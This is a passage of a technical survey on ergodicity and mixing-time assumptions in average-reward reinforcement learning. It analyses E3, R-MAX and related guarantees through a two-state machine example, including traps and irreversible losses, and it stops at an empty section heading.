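# Mixing-time and ergodicity assumptions in average-reward and policy-gradient theory

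## Markov decision processes, recurrence and long-run average reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Much of its theory consists of proofs that an algorithm will find good behaviour, usually with a bound on how long that takes. When the agent learns from one uninterrupted stream of experience and is never reset, such a proof nearly always needs the environment to be one where the effect of the starting state wears off, whatever the agent does. Mixing-time and ergodicity assumptions are the precise versions of this condition. Some quantify how fast the effect wears off, while others require only that the agent can always return to the states that matter.

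Many environments fail the condition. A robot that drives down a steep slope may be unable to climb back, and one that takes a risky route may ruin its own parts. Yu and Heidt (2026) give these examples in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* and say that the usual assumptions exclude practically every real system with irrevocable decisions.

### States, policies and the chain a policy induces

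The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that s′ comes next. The next state depends only on the current state and action. Most of the theory assumes that the state and action sets are finite. A policy gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s.

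A machine with two states, "working" and "broken", illustrates most of the difficulties. In "working", the operator chooses between two actions. "Careful" earns 0.8 and never breaks the machine, while "fast" earns 1 and breaks it with probability 0.1. In "broken", the reward is 0 and the machine returns to "working" with probability p at each step. Nearly everything about the example depends on p, especially on whether p is zero.

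Fixing a policy π turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The probability of moving from s to s′ is P_π(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a). For example, under the "always fast" policy, the chain moves from "working" to "broken" with probability 0.1 and back with probability p.

A state is recurrent if a chain started there returns with probability 1, in which case it returns infinitely often. Otherwise the state is transient, and the chain eventually leaves it for good. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, also distinguish the two by the expected number of visits to a state when the chain starts there, which is infinite if the state is recurrent and finite if it is transient. Recurrent states that can reach one another form a recurrent class, which the chain never leaves once it enters.

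Which states are recurrent depends on both the policy and the environment. With p > 0, "broken" is recurrent under "always fast" because the machine keeps breaking and being repaired. It is transient under "always careful" because the machine never breaks again once repaired. With p = 0, "working" is recurrent under "always careful" and transient under any policy that gives "fast" a positive probability.

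A stationary distribution is a set of probabilities d(s) that one step of the chain leaves unchanged: d(s′) = Σ_s d(s) P_π(s, s′). A chain with a single recurrent class has exactly one, and d(s) is the long-run share of time the chain spends in s, which is 0 for transient states. For "always fast" with p > 0, the flow out of "working", 0.1 · d(working), must equal the flow back, p · d(broken), so d(working) = p/(0.1 + p). A chain with two recurrent classes has infinitely many stationary distributions, because any mixture of the two classes' stationary distributions is also stationary. The long-run shares of time then depend on where the chain starts.

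### Gain, bias and mixing time

The gain of a policy is its long-run average reward per step from a given start state:

g_π(s) = lim (1/T) · E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | start in s], as T → ∞.

"Always careful" has gain 0.8 when started in "working". "Always fast" yields reward 1 in "working" and 0 in "broken", so its gain is the fraction of time the machine works, p/(0.1 + p). This is 0.5 at p = 0.1 and 0.8 at p = 0.4, so "always fast" has the higher gain only when p > 0.4. At p = 0 its gain is 0, because the machine breaks after ten steps on average and yields no reward after that.

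Temporary effects don't change the gain. If p > 0, "always careful" has gain 0.8 even when it starts from "broken", however long the repair takes. The bias of a state, h(s), is the total reward that starting in s yields above or below the gain before the chain settles. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) defines it as the limit of E[Σ (r_t − g_π(s_t))], averaging the partial sums before taking the limit if the chain cycles. The span of the bias is the difference between its largest and smallest values, so it measures the most that a bad start can reduce total reward. For the careful operator, the span is 0.8/p, the reward lost while waiting for a repair. Gain and bias satisfy the Bellman equation g + h = r_π + P_π h, where r_π is the expected reward in each state. Many proofs about average reward start from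 this equation.

Convergence to the stationary distribution is usually measured in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This equals half the sum of the absolute differences state by state. The mixing time of a policy is the number of steps after which, from every start state, the distribution of the current state lies within a fixed distance of the stationary one. Zurek and Chen set the threshold at 1/2 for the sum of absolute differences, or 1/4 in total variation. The exact threshold matters little, because after k mixing times the total variation distance is at most 2⁻ᵏ. Under the "always fast" policy, the distance is multiplied by |0.9 − p| at every step.

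A finite chain can have a well-defined gain but no finite mixing time. For example, a chain that is in state A on even steps and state B on odd ones spends half its time in each, so its average reward exists, but the distribution of its current state never converges to one half each. Such a chain is periodic. Adding a small chance of staying in either state makes it aperiodic, which is why many authors treat aperiodicity as a technicality.

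### From ergodic to multichain

Theorists sort MDPs by the chains that their policies can induce. From narrow to wide, the classes are these:

- Ergodic: under every policy, each state leads to each other state, and the chain has no cycles.
- Unichain: every policy has a single recurrent class, possibly with transient states besides.
- Weakly communicating: apart from states that are transient under every policy, some policy leads from each state to each other state.
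- Multichain: no restriction at all.

Each class contains the one before it (Lee and Ryu; *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, 2026). A weakly communicating MDP with no states that are transient under every policy is communicating.

With p > 0 the machine is unichain. Whatever mixture of actions the operator uses, "working" is recurrent, and "broken" either belongs to the same class or is transient. The machine is not ergodic, because "always careful" never returns to "broken". Some theorems require every policy to revisit every state. A variant in which "careful" also breaks the machine, with a small probability q, is useful for those theorems because it is ergodic when p and q are both positive.

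With p = 0 and q = 0, the policy "always careful" has two recurrent classes, "working" and "broken", so the MDP is multichain. It is also not weakly communicating, because no policy leads from "broken" to "working", and "working" is recurrent under "always careful".

One more change to the example shows the difference between unichain and weakly communicating MDPs. Let p be positive again, and let the operator of a broken machine choose between ordering the repair and leaving the machine alone. The policy "careful, and never order a repair" now has two recurrent classes, so the MDP is no longer unichain, a condition that must hold under every policy, including poor ones. The MDP is still communicating, and therefore weakly communicating, because some policy can return the machine to working order.

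The terminology can mislead, especially "ergodic", which papers define differently. Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, use it to mean that every policy makes each state reachable from every other state, whether or not the resulting chain is periodic. Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues (2019), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes*, also require aperiodicity. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) calls an MDP ergodic if every deterministic policy induces a chain "with a single recurrent class", which, read literally, is the definition of unichain.

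"Unichain" and "multichain" are also used inconsistently. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, at one point include aperiodicity in the definition of unichain. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) reserves multichain for MDPs in which at least one policy has more than one recurrent class, so no MDP is both unichain and multichain, whereas for Lee and Ryu every MDP is multichain. Readers do best to check which of three properties a theorem's proof uses. A single recurrent class makes a policy's gain the same from every starting state. If there are also no transient states, the agent keeps visiting every state. Aperiodicity lets the state distribution at a single late time approximate the long-run fraction of time spent in each state.

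Baumann and colleagues also discuss a sense of "ergodic" that applies to rewards rather than states, in which the average reward along one endless run equals the average over many parallel runs. In their example, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1 per cent risk that someone in the crowd destroys the robot, while a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route looks better per trip, at about 89 points against 80. But a robot that always takes it makes 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, earning about 8,900 points in total, and a robot that takes the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

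Even so, ergodicity in this sense does not rule out ruin. Baumann and colleagues prove that a single recurrent class without cycles is enough for the two averages to agree in the limit. "Always fast" with p = 0 meets that condition because its only recurrent state is "broken", and both averages are 0.

### Closed sets and traps

The wider classes differ from the narrower ones in allowing traps. A set of states is closed if no action can lead out of it. (Yu and Heidt also describe sets as closed under one particular policy, which is a weaker property. For example, "working" is closed under "always careful", but another action can lead out of it.) A trap is a closed set from which the best attainable gain is lower than it is from some state outside. With p = 0 and q = 0, "broken" is a trap, because the best gain from there is 0 and the best gain from "working" is 0.8.

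In a weakly communicating MDP, the optimal gain is the same from every starting state because the process cannot get trapped away from the set of states that can all reach one another. Any closed set contains recurrent states, which belong to this communicating set, so the closed set must contain all of it. The table lists the cases for the original machine.

| Repair probability p | Breakage under "careful", q | Narrowest class | Trap |
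|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | ergodic | none |
| positive | 0 | unichain | none |
| 0 | 0 | multichain | "broken" |
| 0 | positive | unichain | none |

In the last row, even careful work eventually breaks a machine that nobody can repair, so every policy ends in "broken" and has gain 0. "Broken" is still a closed set, but it is not a trap under the definition, because the best gain outside it is no higher than the gain inside. The unichain assumption can still hold when no policy can avoid ruin.

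An irreversible transition can also lead to a better state. Bartlett and Tewari construct a two-state MDP in which the upper state gives a reward of 1 at every step and has no exit. The lower state gives slightly less and has one action that stays there and another that sometimes leads to the upper state. This MDP contains no trap. They present it as weakly communicating, but it does not meet their own definition, because an agent can also stay in the lower state forever.

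When there is a trap, the best gain g*(s) varies from state to state, and the theory needs an extra optimality equation, g*(s) = max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) g*(s′), which holds trivially when g* is constant. On the machine with p = 0 and q = 0, this equation rules out "fast" without comparing immediate rewards, because the expected gain from the next state is 0.8 after "careful" but only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 after "fast".

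### One trajectory or many episodes

In the learning problem, the agent does not know the transition probabilities. At each step it observes the current state and chooses an action based on everything it has seen so far. Wei and colleagues measure its performance by its regret after T steps, R_T = Σ (g* − r(s_t, a_t)), which is the total shortfall relative to earning the best gain, g*, at every step. With rewards between 0 and 1, regret can grow at most in proportion to T. Learning guarantees usually establish that it grows more slowly than T, so that the agent's average reward converges to the best possible.

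No algorithm can guarantee this for all MDPs because, as Bartlett and Tewari note, the agent may enter a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards. Comparing the agent only with the best policy from its own start state does not help when its own exploration leads it into such a state. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes an extreme example, due to Marcus Hutter, in which one action leads to reward 0 forever and the other to reward 1 forever. If a second environment swaps the two actions, an agent that does not know which environment it is in has to guess, and its expected regret is at least T/2 in at least one of them.

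The machine example shows the same problem without a forced first guess. Suppose the learner may be in either of two worlds. In the safe one, "fast" never breaks the machine, and the best gain is 1. In the dangerous one, "fast" breaks it with probability 0.1 and p = 0, so the best gain is 0.8. The two worlds look the same until the first breakage. For its regret in the safe world to grow more slowly than T, a learner must use "careful" on a vanishing share of steps, so it must keep choosing "fast" forever. In the dangerous world, the same learner is certain to break the machine eventually, and it then loses 0.8 at every step. A learner that stops trying "fast" avoids this risk but loses 0.2 per step in the safe world. If p is positive, each breakage lasts 1/p steps on average, so the learner can try "fast" to find out which world it is in without risking a permanent loss.

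Wei and colleagues describe weak communication as necessary for low regret, which is a little too strong as a statement about single MDPs. In Bartlett and Tewari's example with the upward door, a learner that keeps trying both actions soon crosses to the better state and loses only a bounded amount in expectation. The difficulty arises when an action can instead trap the learner in a worse state.

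*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) instead assumes recoverability directly. Switching to the optimal policy at any time must bring back most of the value that following it from the start would have given. Weakly communicating environments with finitely many states satisfy this assumption, even if the agent only partly observes the state, as long as the agent's effective horizon (the stretch of future reward that still carries weight) keeps growing. Under geometric discounting, where each later reward counts for a fixed fraction less, the horizon stays fixed, so recovery would have to keep getting faster and weak communication is no longer enough.

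Two other ways of gathering data remove this difficulty. The first is to use a simulator, which returns a sample of the next state for any state and action the learner chooses. A breakage then uses only one sample, and the learner can query any other state next. Zurek and Chen study general MDPs in this setting for that reason. The second is to learn in episodes, with a reset after each.

Huang's *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that resets guarantee a unique stationary distribution under every policy, a property that theorists of continual learning have to assume. Huang treats the episodes as one endless process, in which the end of each episode leads straight into the start of the next. The proof requires that all episodes begin in the same way and that their average length is finite under every policy. Any state that a policy ever visits can then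 be reached within one episode of a reset, so the chain can get from any such state to any other within two episodes. The expected time to return to each state is also finite. These two facts imply the unique stationary distribution, in which each state's share is 1 divided by its expected return time. The distribution at a single time step converges to the stationary one only if episode lengths vary enough to prevent a cycle.

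A reset every 20 steps therefore repairs the machine even when p = 0, and a breakage affects at most the rest of the episode. The episode length must be finite, because if an episode ended only when the machine broke, "always careful" would never finish one. Huang notes the same problem in a pole-balancing task without a time limit, where a good enough policy keeps the pole up forever and the task never resets.

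## The ε-return mixing time in the E3 algorithm

The finite-time guarantees of the mid-1990s that came closest to single-stream learning also relied on resets. Fiechter's algorithms of 1994 and 1997, for example, let the agent reset to a start state at any time. E3, short for "Explicit Explore or Exploit", needs no resets. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, prove that it earns near-optimal average reward within a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, credit it as the first algorithm with such a guarantee for MDPs.

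The polynomial depends on the ε-return mixing time, which measures how long a policy needs before its average reward so far settles near its gain. Kearns and Singh (1998) had already defined this parameter in a manuscript of the same title.

### Why average reward needs a time scale

A policy's gain is a limit, so it gives no information about the first thousand steps. One policy may lead the agent to a remote state with high rewards but earn little on the way, while another earns a moderate reward at once, so which is better depends on how many steps the agent has.

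Kearns and Singh illustrate this with a process that has two states and only one action. State 0 gives no reward and leads to state 1 with a small probability Δ at each step. State 1 gives reward R at each step, and the process never leaves it. The gain is R from either state, but a process that starts in state 0 takes 1/Δ steps on average to reach state 1. No learner starting there can average close to R in many fewer steps than that. A learner can therefore only be expected to compete with a policy in an amount of time comparable to what the policy itself needs to approach its gain.

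To make this precise, let U_π(s, T) be the expected average reward over the first T steps of policy π from state s. The ε-return mixing time of π is the smallest T such that

|U_π(s, T′) − g_π| ≤ ε for every start state s and every T′ ≥ T.

In the two-state process, the average after T steps from state 0 falls short of R by R(1 − (1 − Δ)ᵀ)/(ΔT). For small ε, the ε-return mixing time is therefore about R/(εΔ). Kearns and Singh give the order as 1/Δ, which treats R and ε as fixed. The factor 1/ε appears because the zero rewards at the start stay in the average, and later rewards only reduce their weight.

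The ε-return mixing time depends only on rewards, while the ordinary mixing time depends on the distribution over states, so the two can differ greatly. Suppose a machine always earns a reward of 0.8 and, at each step, is moved between two rooms with probability one in a million. The ordinary mixing time is about 350,000 steps, because the starting room affects the distribution over rooms for about that long, but the ε-return mixing time is 1. A periodic chain that alternates between rewards of 1 and 0 has no finite ordinary mixing time, but its average reward after T steps is within 1/(2T) of one half, so its ε-return mixing time is about 1/(2ε).

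Lemma 1 of Kearns and Singh's paper bounds the ε-return mixing time in terms of the standard mixing time, which measures convergence to the stationary distribution. Let N be the number of states and Rmax the largest expected reward, with all rewards non-negative. Let T be the time after which the probability of each state stays within ε/(N·Rmax) of its stationary value. Then the ε-return mixing time is at most 3T·Rmax/ε. The paper omits the proof, which is short. After step T, the errors in the N state probabilities add up to at most ε/Rmax, or ε/(2Rmax) in total variation, so the expected reward at each later step is within ε/2 of the gain. At each of the first T steps, the expected reward may differ from the gain by as much as Rmax. In an average over at least 3T·Rmax/ε steps, these early differences contribute at most ε/3, so the total error is below ε.

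### The benchmark

Kearns and Singh compare the learner with the class Π(T, ε) of policies whose ε-return mixing time is at most T. The highest gain in this class is opt(T, ε). They state their main theorem first for unichain MDPs. With probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of actions polynomial in N, T, 1/ε, 1/δ and Rmax, the average reward E3 has actually earned exceeds opt(T, ε) − ε. If T is large enough that Π(T, ε) includes an optimal policy, opt(T, ε) equals the best gain g*.

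The definition uses the worst start state, so it can exclude a very good policy. Suppose the machine has repair probability p = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. "Always careful" earns 0.8 per step if the machine starts out working, but from "broken" it needs 800 steps before its average comes within 0.1 of that. "Always fast" has a gain of 0.09, and its average comes within 0.1 of that in 83 steps from either state. For any T from 83 to 799, the class contains "always fast" but not "always careful", and the benchmark is 0.09. The benchmark rises to 0.8 at T = 800, when "always careful" enters the class.

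### How E3 explores and exploits

E3 builds a model of the environment from its own experience, one state at a time. For every state it has visited, it records the average reward and how often each action led to each next state. A state counts as "known" once the agent has tried every action there so often that these estimates are reliable. The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

1. In a state that is not yet known, take the action tried least often there. Kearns and Singh call this balanced wandering.
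2. On reaching a known state, use the model to compute two plans for the next T steps. One maximises reward within the known states, and the other maximises the chance of leaving them.
3. If the first plan is good enough, follow it for T steps. Otherwise follow the second, and return to balanced wandering as soon as it reaches a state that is not known.

If a state needs m visits to become known, then at least one of the N states must be known after N(m − 1) + 1 steps of wandering, and all of them must be known after N·m steps.

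The two plans come from what the paper calls the known-state MDP. It keeps the known states, their rewards and the transitions among them, and adds one absorbing state, with reward 0, that represents all other states. Every transition out of the known set leads to this absorbing state. E3 has only an estimate of this MDP, so the first step is to prove that the estimate is accurate enough for planning.

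The simulation lemma states that if every transition probability and expected reward in a model is within a small multiple of (ε/(N·T·Rmax))² of its true value, then a policy's T-step average reward in the model is within ε of its T-step average in the true process. The proof sets aside very rare transitions, which a path of T steps is unlikely to cross. For the remaining transitions, a small absolute error is also a small relative error, and the relative errors compound only slightly over T steps. Brafman and Tennenholtz later improved the required accuracy to ε/(N·T·Rmax), without the square. Their proof replaces the true transition probabilities with the model's, one time step at a time, and shows that each of the T replacements changes the average by at most ε/T.

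Kearns and Singh state the undiscounted lemma only for policies that mix within about T steps, but their proof doesn't use this restriction, and Brafman and Tennenholtz's version holds for every policy. So up to this point, T is only a planning horizon.

The analysis centres on the explore-or-exploit lemma. From any known state s, and for any α between 0 and 1, either some policy comes within α of the best T-step average return in the full MDP, even when only its rewards in known states are counted, or some policy has probability at least α/Rmax of leaving the known set within T steps, or both.

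The proof starts with the policy that is best over T steps in the full MDP and divides its paths into those that stay within the known states and those that leave. The paths that stay contribute no more than the policy would earn in the known-state MDP. If that amount is more than α short of the policy's return in the full MDP, the paths that leave must contribute at least α. No path averages more than Rmax per step, so the paths that leave must have total probability at least α/Rmax.

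The learner can determine which case applies by computation alone, using two runs of value iteration, which works backwards from the last step and picks the best action for each state and number of steps remaining. The first run uses the estimated rewards. The second sets the reward of the extra state to Rmax and all others to 0, so that the best plan is the one most likely to reach that state. Each run takes on the order of N²T operations.

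### Where the proof uses mixing

An exploitation plan is nearly optimal for the next T steps from the current state, but the theorem concerns gain, and each block of T steps starts wherever the previous one ended. By the definition of the ε-return mixing time, a policy in Π(T, ε) earns an average reward over T steps that is within ε of its gain, from *every* starting state. The best T-step plan from the current state earns at least as much as that policy would, whatever the agent did before, so the agent can plan one block at a time and ignore the state in which each block ends.

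According to Kearns and Singh, a state becomes known after a number of visits of order (N·T·Rmax/ε)⁴, times the variance of the rewards and a logarithmic factor. Each attempt to explore succeeds with probability at least ε/(2Rmax), which limits the number of attempts. The agent must then exploit for about Rmax/ε blocks per block of exploration to make up for the low rewards it may have earned while exploring. The total number of actions is therefore of order N⁵T⁵(Rmax/ε)⁶, leaving out the variance and logarithmic factors.

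For the two-state machine with T = 800 and ε = 0.1, the bound is roughly 10²² steps. Kearns and Singh did not seriously try to get small bounds, and they say theirs are far too large to show practical relevance. The polynomial dependence mattered because earlier results for general MDPs gave no finite-time bound.

### When the learner does not know T

The version described so far needs two inputs that a learner would not normally have, opt(T, ε) and T. E3 can easily do without opt(T, ε) by computing the exploration plan first and following it whenever its chance of leaving the known states exceeds ε/(2Rmax). If the chance is lower, the explore-or-exploit lemma guarantees that the exploitation plan is near-optimal. The drawback is that the agent explores every state it can reach in a reasonable time before it exploits anything. Kearns and Singh suggest a variant that instead explores with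 a probability that falls as 1/t, where t is the number of actions taken so far.

The algorithm does not need to know T in advance if it is run in full with T = 1, then T = 2, T = 3 and so on. If the run for a given T takes P(T) steps, all the runs up to that T take at most T·P(T) steps, which is still polynomial. Once the guesses pass the true value, every further run earns near-optimal reward, and these runs eventually outweigh the earlier ones in the average.

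Brafman and Tennenholtz, who use the same technique, point out that the procedure never stops, so the guess eventually becomes exponentially larger than the true mixing time, and planning over such a long horizon takes exponential computation. They do not consider this a serious problem, because it happens only after an exponential number of steps, and the agent behaves near-optimally for most of that time.

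The technique also depends on the early runs doing no lasting harm. While its guess is too low, the learner plans over a horizon too short to include the consequences of its actions. The proof treats the resulting losses as a finite amount that later runs offset.

### "Youthful mistakes" and the worst start state

Kearns and Singh state the same assumption explicitly when they compare learning with and without discounting. They write that an undiscounted learner can recover from its "youthful mistakes", meaning the low reward it earns early on, because its return is an average. With discounting, early rewards carry the most weight, so later rewards cannot make up for low early ones.

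The remark is correct for unichain MDPs. Each policy has the same gain from every state, so no action can reduce the long-run average reward the agent can achieve. Irreversible harm is possible only when no policy avoids it, as with the unrepairable machine that eventually breaks even with careful work.

In a multichain MDP an early mistake can be permanent. Section 7 of the paper extends the result to this case and offers two ways of doing so. One is to ask only that the algorithm reach, in polynomial time, some state from which it has a near-optimal policy. The other keeps the comparison with gain but changes the benchmark. Each policy now counts for its gain from its worst start state, and the benchmark is

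opt(T, ε) = max over π in Π(T, ε) of min over s of g_π(s).

The definition of the ε-return mixing time changes accordingly, requiring the average reward from s to approach g_π(s), the gain from s. With these definitions, the undiscounted theorem extends to arbitrary MDPs without further modification.

The machine with p = 0 and q = 0 shows what the extended theorem guarantees when there is a trap. Suppose the same two actions are available in "broken" and neither has any effect. The agent starts in "working", which is not yet known, so balanced wandering alternates between "careful" and "fast". On average the machine breaks at the tenth use of "fast", around step 20. For "working" to become known first, the machine would have to survive every trial the definition requires. The chance of surviving even 100 trials is about 1 in 38,000, and with T = 10 and ε = 0.1 the formula requires more than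 a billion.

After the breakage, the agent wanders in "broken" until that state is known, then computes its two plans. The model contains no way out, so the exploration plan cannot succeed. The exploitation plan earns 0, which is the best possible from that state, and the agent follows this plan forever.

The theorem still holds. Every policy, including "always careful", has gain 0 from "broken", so the benchmark is 0 for every T. The agent's average reward has to exceed −ε. Rewards are never negative, so any learner meets the guarantee, even one that deliberately breaks the machine.

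The mixing time does not reveal this problem either. Under the revised definition, "always careful" has an ε-return mixing time of 1 when p = 0, because its average return over any number of steps is exactly 0.8 from "working" and 0 from "broken". When p is small but positive, the same policy has a very long mixing time, which grows as 1/p.

The machine would still break if the agent knew every transition probability and never explored. The agent plans T steps at a time and assigns no value to the machine's state at the end of a block. With one step left, "fast" gives a reward of 1 and "careful" gives 0.8, so the agent chooses "fast". "Fast" is also better with two steps left (1.9 against 1.8) and three (2.71 against 2.7), and "careful" becomes better only with four. Each block therefore ends with three uses of "fast", which break the machine with probability 0.27, so the machine lasts fewer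 than four blocks on average. Increasing T lengthens the blocks but doesn't change the last three steps. Planning in blocks is safe only if the agent can achieve the benchmark gain from any state in which a block ends, and the worst-start benchmark meets that condition here because it is 0.

Brafman and Tennenholtz adopt the same benchmark and defend it as "the only reasonable choice". They imagine a learner in a state where one action is right and any other leads to a state of very low value. Without prior knowledge, the learner cannot tell that the action is right unless it tries the others. It can learn to behave well only in states it can visit many times. They add that their results are mainly of interest when every state is reachable from every other under any fixed choice of policies.

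This is a sound argument against a more demanding benchmark, because a learner that may be in either the safe or the dangerous version of the machine cannot do well in both. But it does not make the worst start state informative, and the minimum is sometimes lower than it needs to be. Suppose nothing, including "fast", ever breaks the machine, but the MDP still contains a "broken" state with no exit. E3 would soon learn to earn 1 per step from "working", yet the benchmark is 0 because the minimum includes "broken", which an agent starting in "working" can never reach. The paper's other option, a near-optimal policy from the state the agent has reached, describes this case more accurately.

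### The discounted guarantee

The theorem for the discounted version of E3 gives the more modest guarantee from the outset. The algorithm halts in some state s and outputs a policy whose discounted value from s is within ε of the best possible from s. Its horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, up to a logarithmic term, where γ is the discount factor. The same horizon works for every policy, so the theorem needs no mixing time and applies unchanged to multichain MDPs.

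On the machine with p = 0, the first state to become known is almost certainly "broken". The algorithm halts there and outputs a policy with value 0, which is optimal.

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "hand-raising" criterion, since the learner only has to stop and announce that it knows what to do from its current state, even if the prospects there are poor. Their stronger criterion requires that, after enough steps, the states the learner visits are on average almost as valuable as those an optimal policy visits in the long run. The learner must therefore leave a poor state if an optimal policy would eventually leave it for a better one. They suspect that E3 already meets this standard. But they assume throughout that every policy's stationary distribution is independent of the start state, which rules out the machine with p =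 0.

In *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade (2003) finds the contrast between the two versions of the theorem somewhat artificial and remarks that mixing seems "irrelevant to the behavior" of E3. The algorithm plans over T steps and acts, whether or not any policy mixes in that time. Kakade therefore drops mixing from the guarantee and counts the steps at which the algorithm's expected reward over its planning horizon falls more than ε short of the best possible from its current state. For a modified version of Brafman and Tennenholtz's R-MAX algorithm, this number has a polynomial bound that does not depend on how long the agent runs. Under suitable ergodicity assumptions, this result implies the earlier statement about mixing policies.

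Kakade says explicitly that the bound covers only the states the agent visits. With the broken machine, only the roughly 20 steps before the breakage can count as mistakes. After that, the agent earns 0, which is the best possible reward from a broken machine, so every step is optimal. By contrast, regret measured against "always careful" is about 800,000 after a million steps.

### What later algorithms kept

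R-MAX replaced the explicit choice between exploring and exploiting with optimism. In its model, every action the agent has not tried often enough leads to a fictitious state that gives the maximum reward forever. The agent always follows the best T-step plan in this model, which either earns near-optimal reward or leads it to try one of these actions. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove the result for two-player zero-sum games, which include MDPs as a special case. They keep E3's ε-return mixing time, its worst-start benchmark and its method of trying T = 1, 2, 3 and so on. R-MAX also has the same weakness, because the action "fast" looks like the best one available when the agent has not tried it.

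Their definition of the mixing time is one-sided, so the average reward may exceed the policy's value but must not fall more than ε below it. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) restates the parameter in the same form. The difference from the two-sided definition matters for traps. At p = 0, "always fast" earns well above its gain of 0 until the machine breaks, so it takes about 10/ε steps to mix under the two-sided definition but only one step under the one-sided definition.

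In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) discuss E3 and R-MAX among the methods with provable exploration guarantees. They object that most such methods rely on ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. They argue that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them to any reasonable extent, and that the guarantees would then cease to hold. This is not quite accurate for E3, because its multichain theorem would remain true, but the theorem would no longer be useful in practice.

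Their method allows only exploration from which the agent could still return to its home state with at least a chosen probability. If that probability is 0.9, the agent may use "fast" once but not twice. The agent must judge the risk from prior beliefs about the transition probabilities, so it needs some information about dangerous actions before it tries them, whereas E3 starts with no such information.

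*Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2021) extends E3 more directly. Its algorithm gives each action a safety cost as well as a reward and has to keep the expected total cost within a budget. When the agent is wandering in unknown states and risks exceeding the budget, a third kind of policy, the escape policy, takes it back to the known states as quickly as possible. This would cut balanced wandering short where E3 carries on. But the paper also assumes a limited diameter, meaning that for any two states some policy gets from the first to the second in a bounded expected number of steps. The machine's diameter is the larger of 10 and 1/p, so this assumption excludes p = 0 and the escape policy can always reach the known states.

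The ε-return mixing time is still in use. *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (2021) estimates it empirically in environments where the agent switches between tasks, by comparing average rewards over finite periods from different start states with the long-run average. The trick of guessing T was less influential. According to *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019), average-reward algorithms at the time required an upper bound on the mixing time as an input.

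The condition also came to cover more policies. In E3, the bound T applies only to the policies in the benchmark, and the algorithm may pass through any number of slowly mixing policies while it learns. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) describes a common approach to finite-time analysis that instead assumes one bound on the mixing times of a whole class of policies.

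## What the long-run average reward does not count

Most later theory, including the guarantees for E3 and R-MAX, ranks policies by gain. Gain leaves out some losses entirely, even some irreversible ones.

### Why a finite loss leaves the gain unchanged

If two streams of reward differ only in the first K steps, and by at most C at each step, then their totals after T steps differ by at most KC and their averages by at most KC/T. This bound tends to 0 as T grows, so both streams have the same gain.

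For example, the careful operator of the machine earns 0.8 per step. If an outage wipes out the reward from the first 1,000 steps, the average is 0.72 after 10,000 steps and 0.7992 after a million. If the operator instead suffers a single loss of 1,000,000, the average is −0.2 after a million steps and 0.799 after a billion. The gain is exactly 0.8 in both cases. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) write in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that the average return "ignores any return gathered in finite time". A loss affects the gain only if it keeps recurring. A loss of C every K steps lowers the gain by C/K.

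### Three kinds of irreversible event

The simplest irreversible event is a one-off loss that doesn't affect later rewards. Suppose the machine arrives in a crate with an irreplaceable instrument worth 1,000. The operator can unpack gently, which takes ten steps without reward, or tear the crate open in one step and destroy the instrument, for a reward of −1,000. Either way, the machine then earns 0.8 per step forever. Both policies therefore have gain 0.8, even though one destroys the instrument.

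An agent may also pass through states that it never sees again, such as a long commissioning period before normal operation. When a policy has a single recurrent class, its gain is Σ d(s) r_π(s), where d is the stationary distribution. Transient states have d(s) = 0, so their rewards could take any value without changing the gain. (Formally, the one-off loss is a special case. An event that can happen only once must happen in a state that the agent leaves for good.)

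The gain does count a permanent fall in reward per step. If tearing the crate open also bends a shaft, so that the machine earns 0.7 per step instead of 0.8, the gain falls by the full 0.1, no matter when the damage happens.

Discounting gives almost the opposite weights. With discount factor γ, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. Multiplying the discounted total by 1 − γ converts it to a reward per step. The first K steps then have a combined weight of 1 − γᴷ, and all later steps have γᴷ. In the gain, the first K steps have weight 0 and the later steps have weight 1. The table compares the two criteria for a machine that would otherwise earn 0.8 per step.

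| Event | Drop in gain | Drop in discounted reward per step, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 1,000 at the first step | 0 | 10 |
| No reward for the first 1,000 steps | 0 | 0.79997 |
| Permanent fall from 0.8 to 0.7 after 1,000 steps | 0.1 | 0.000004 |

### Permanent losses and very long ones

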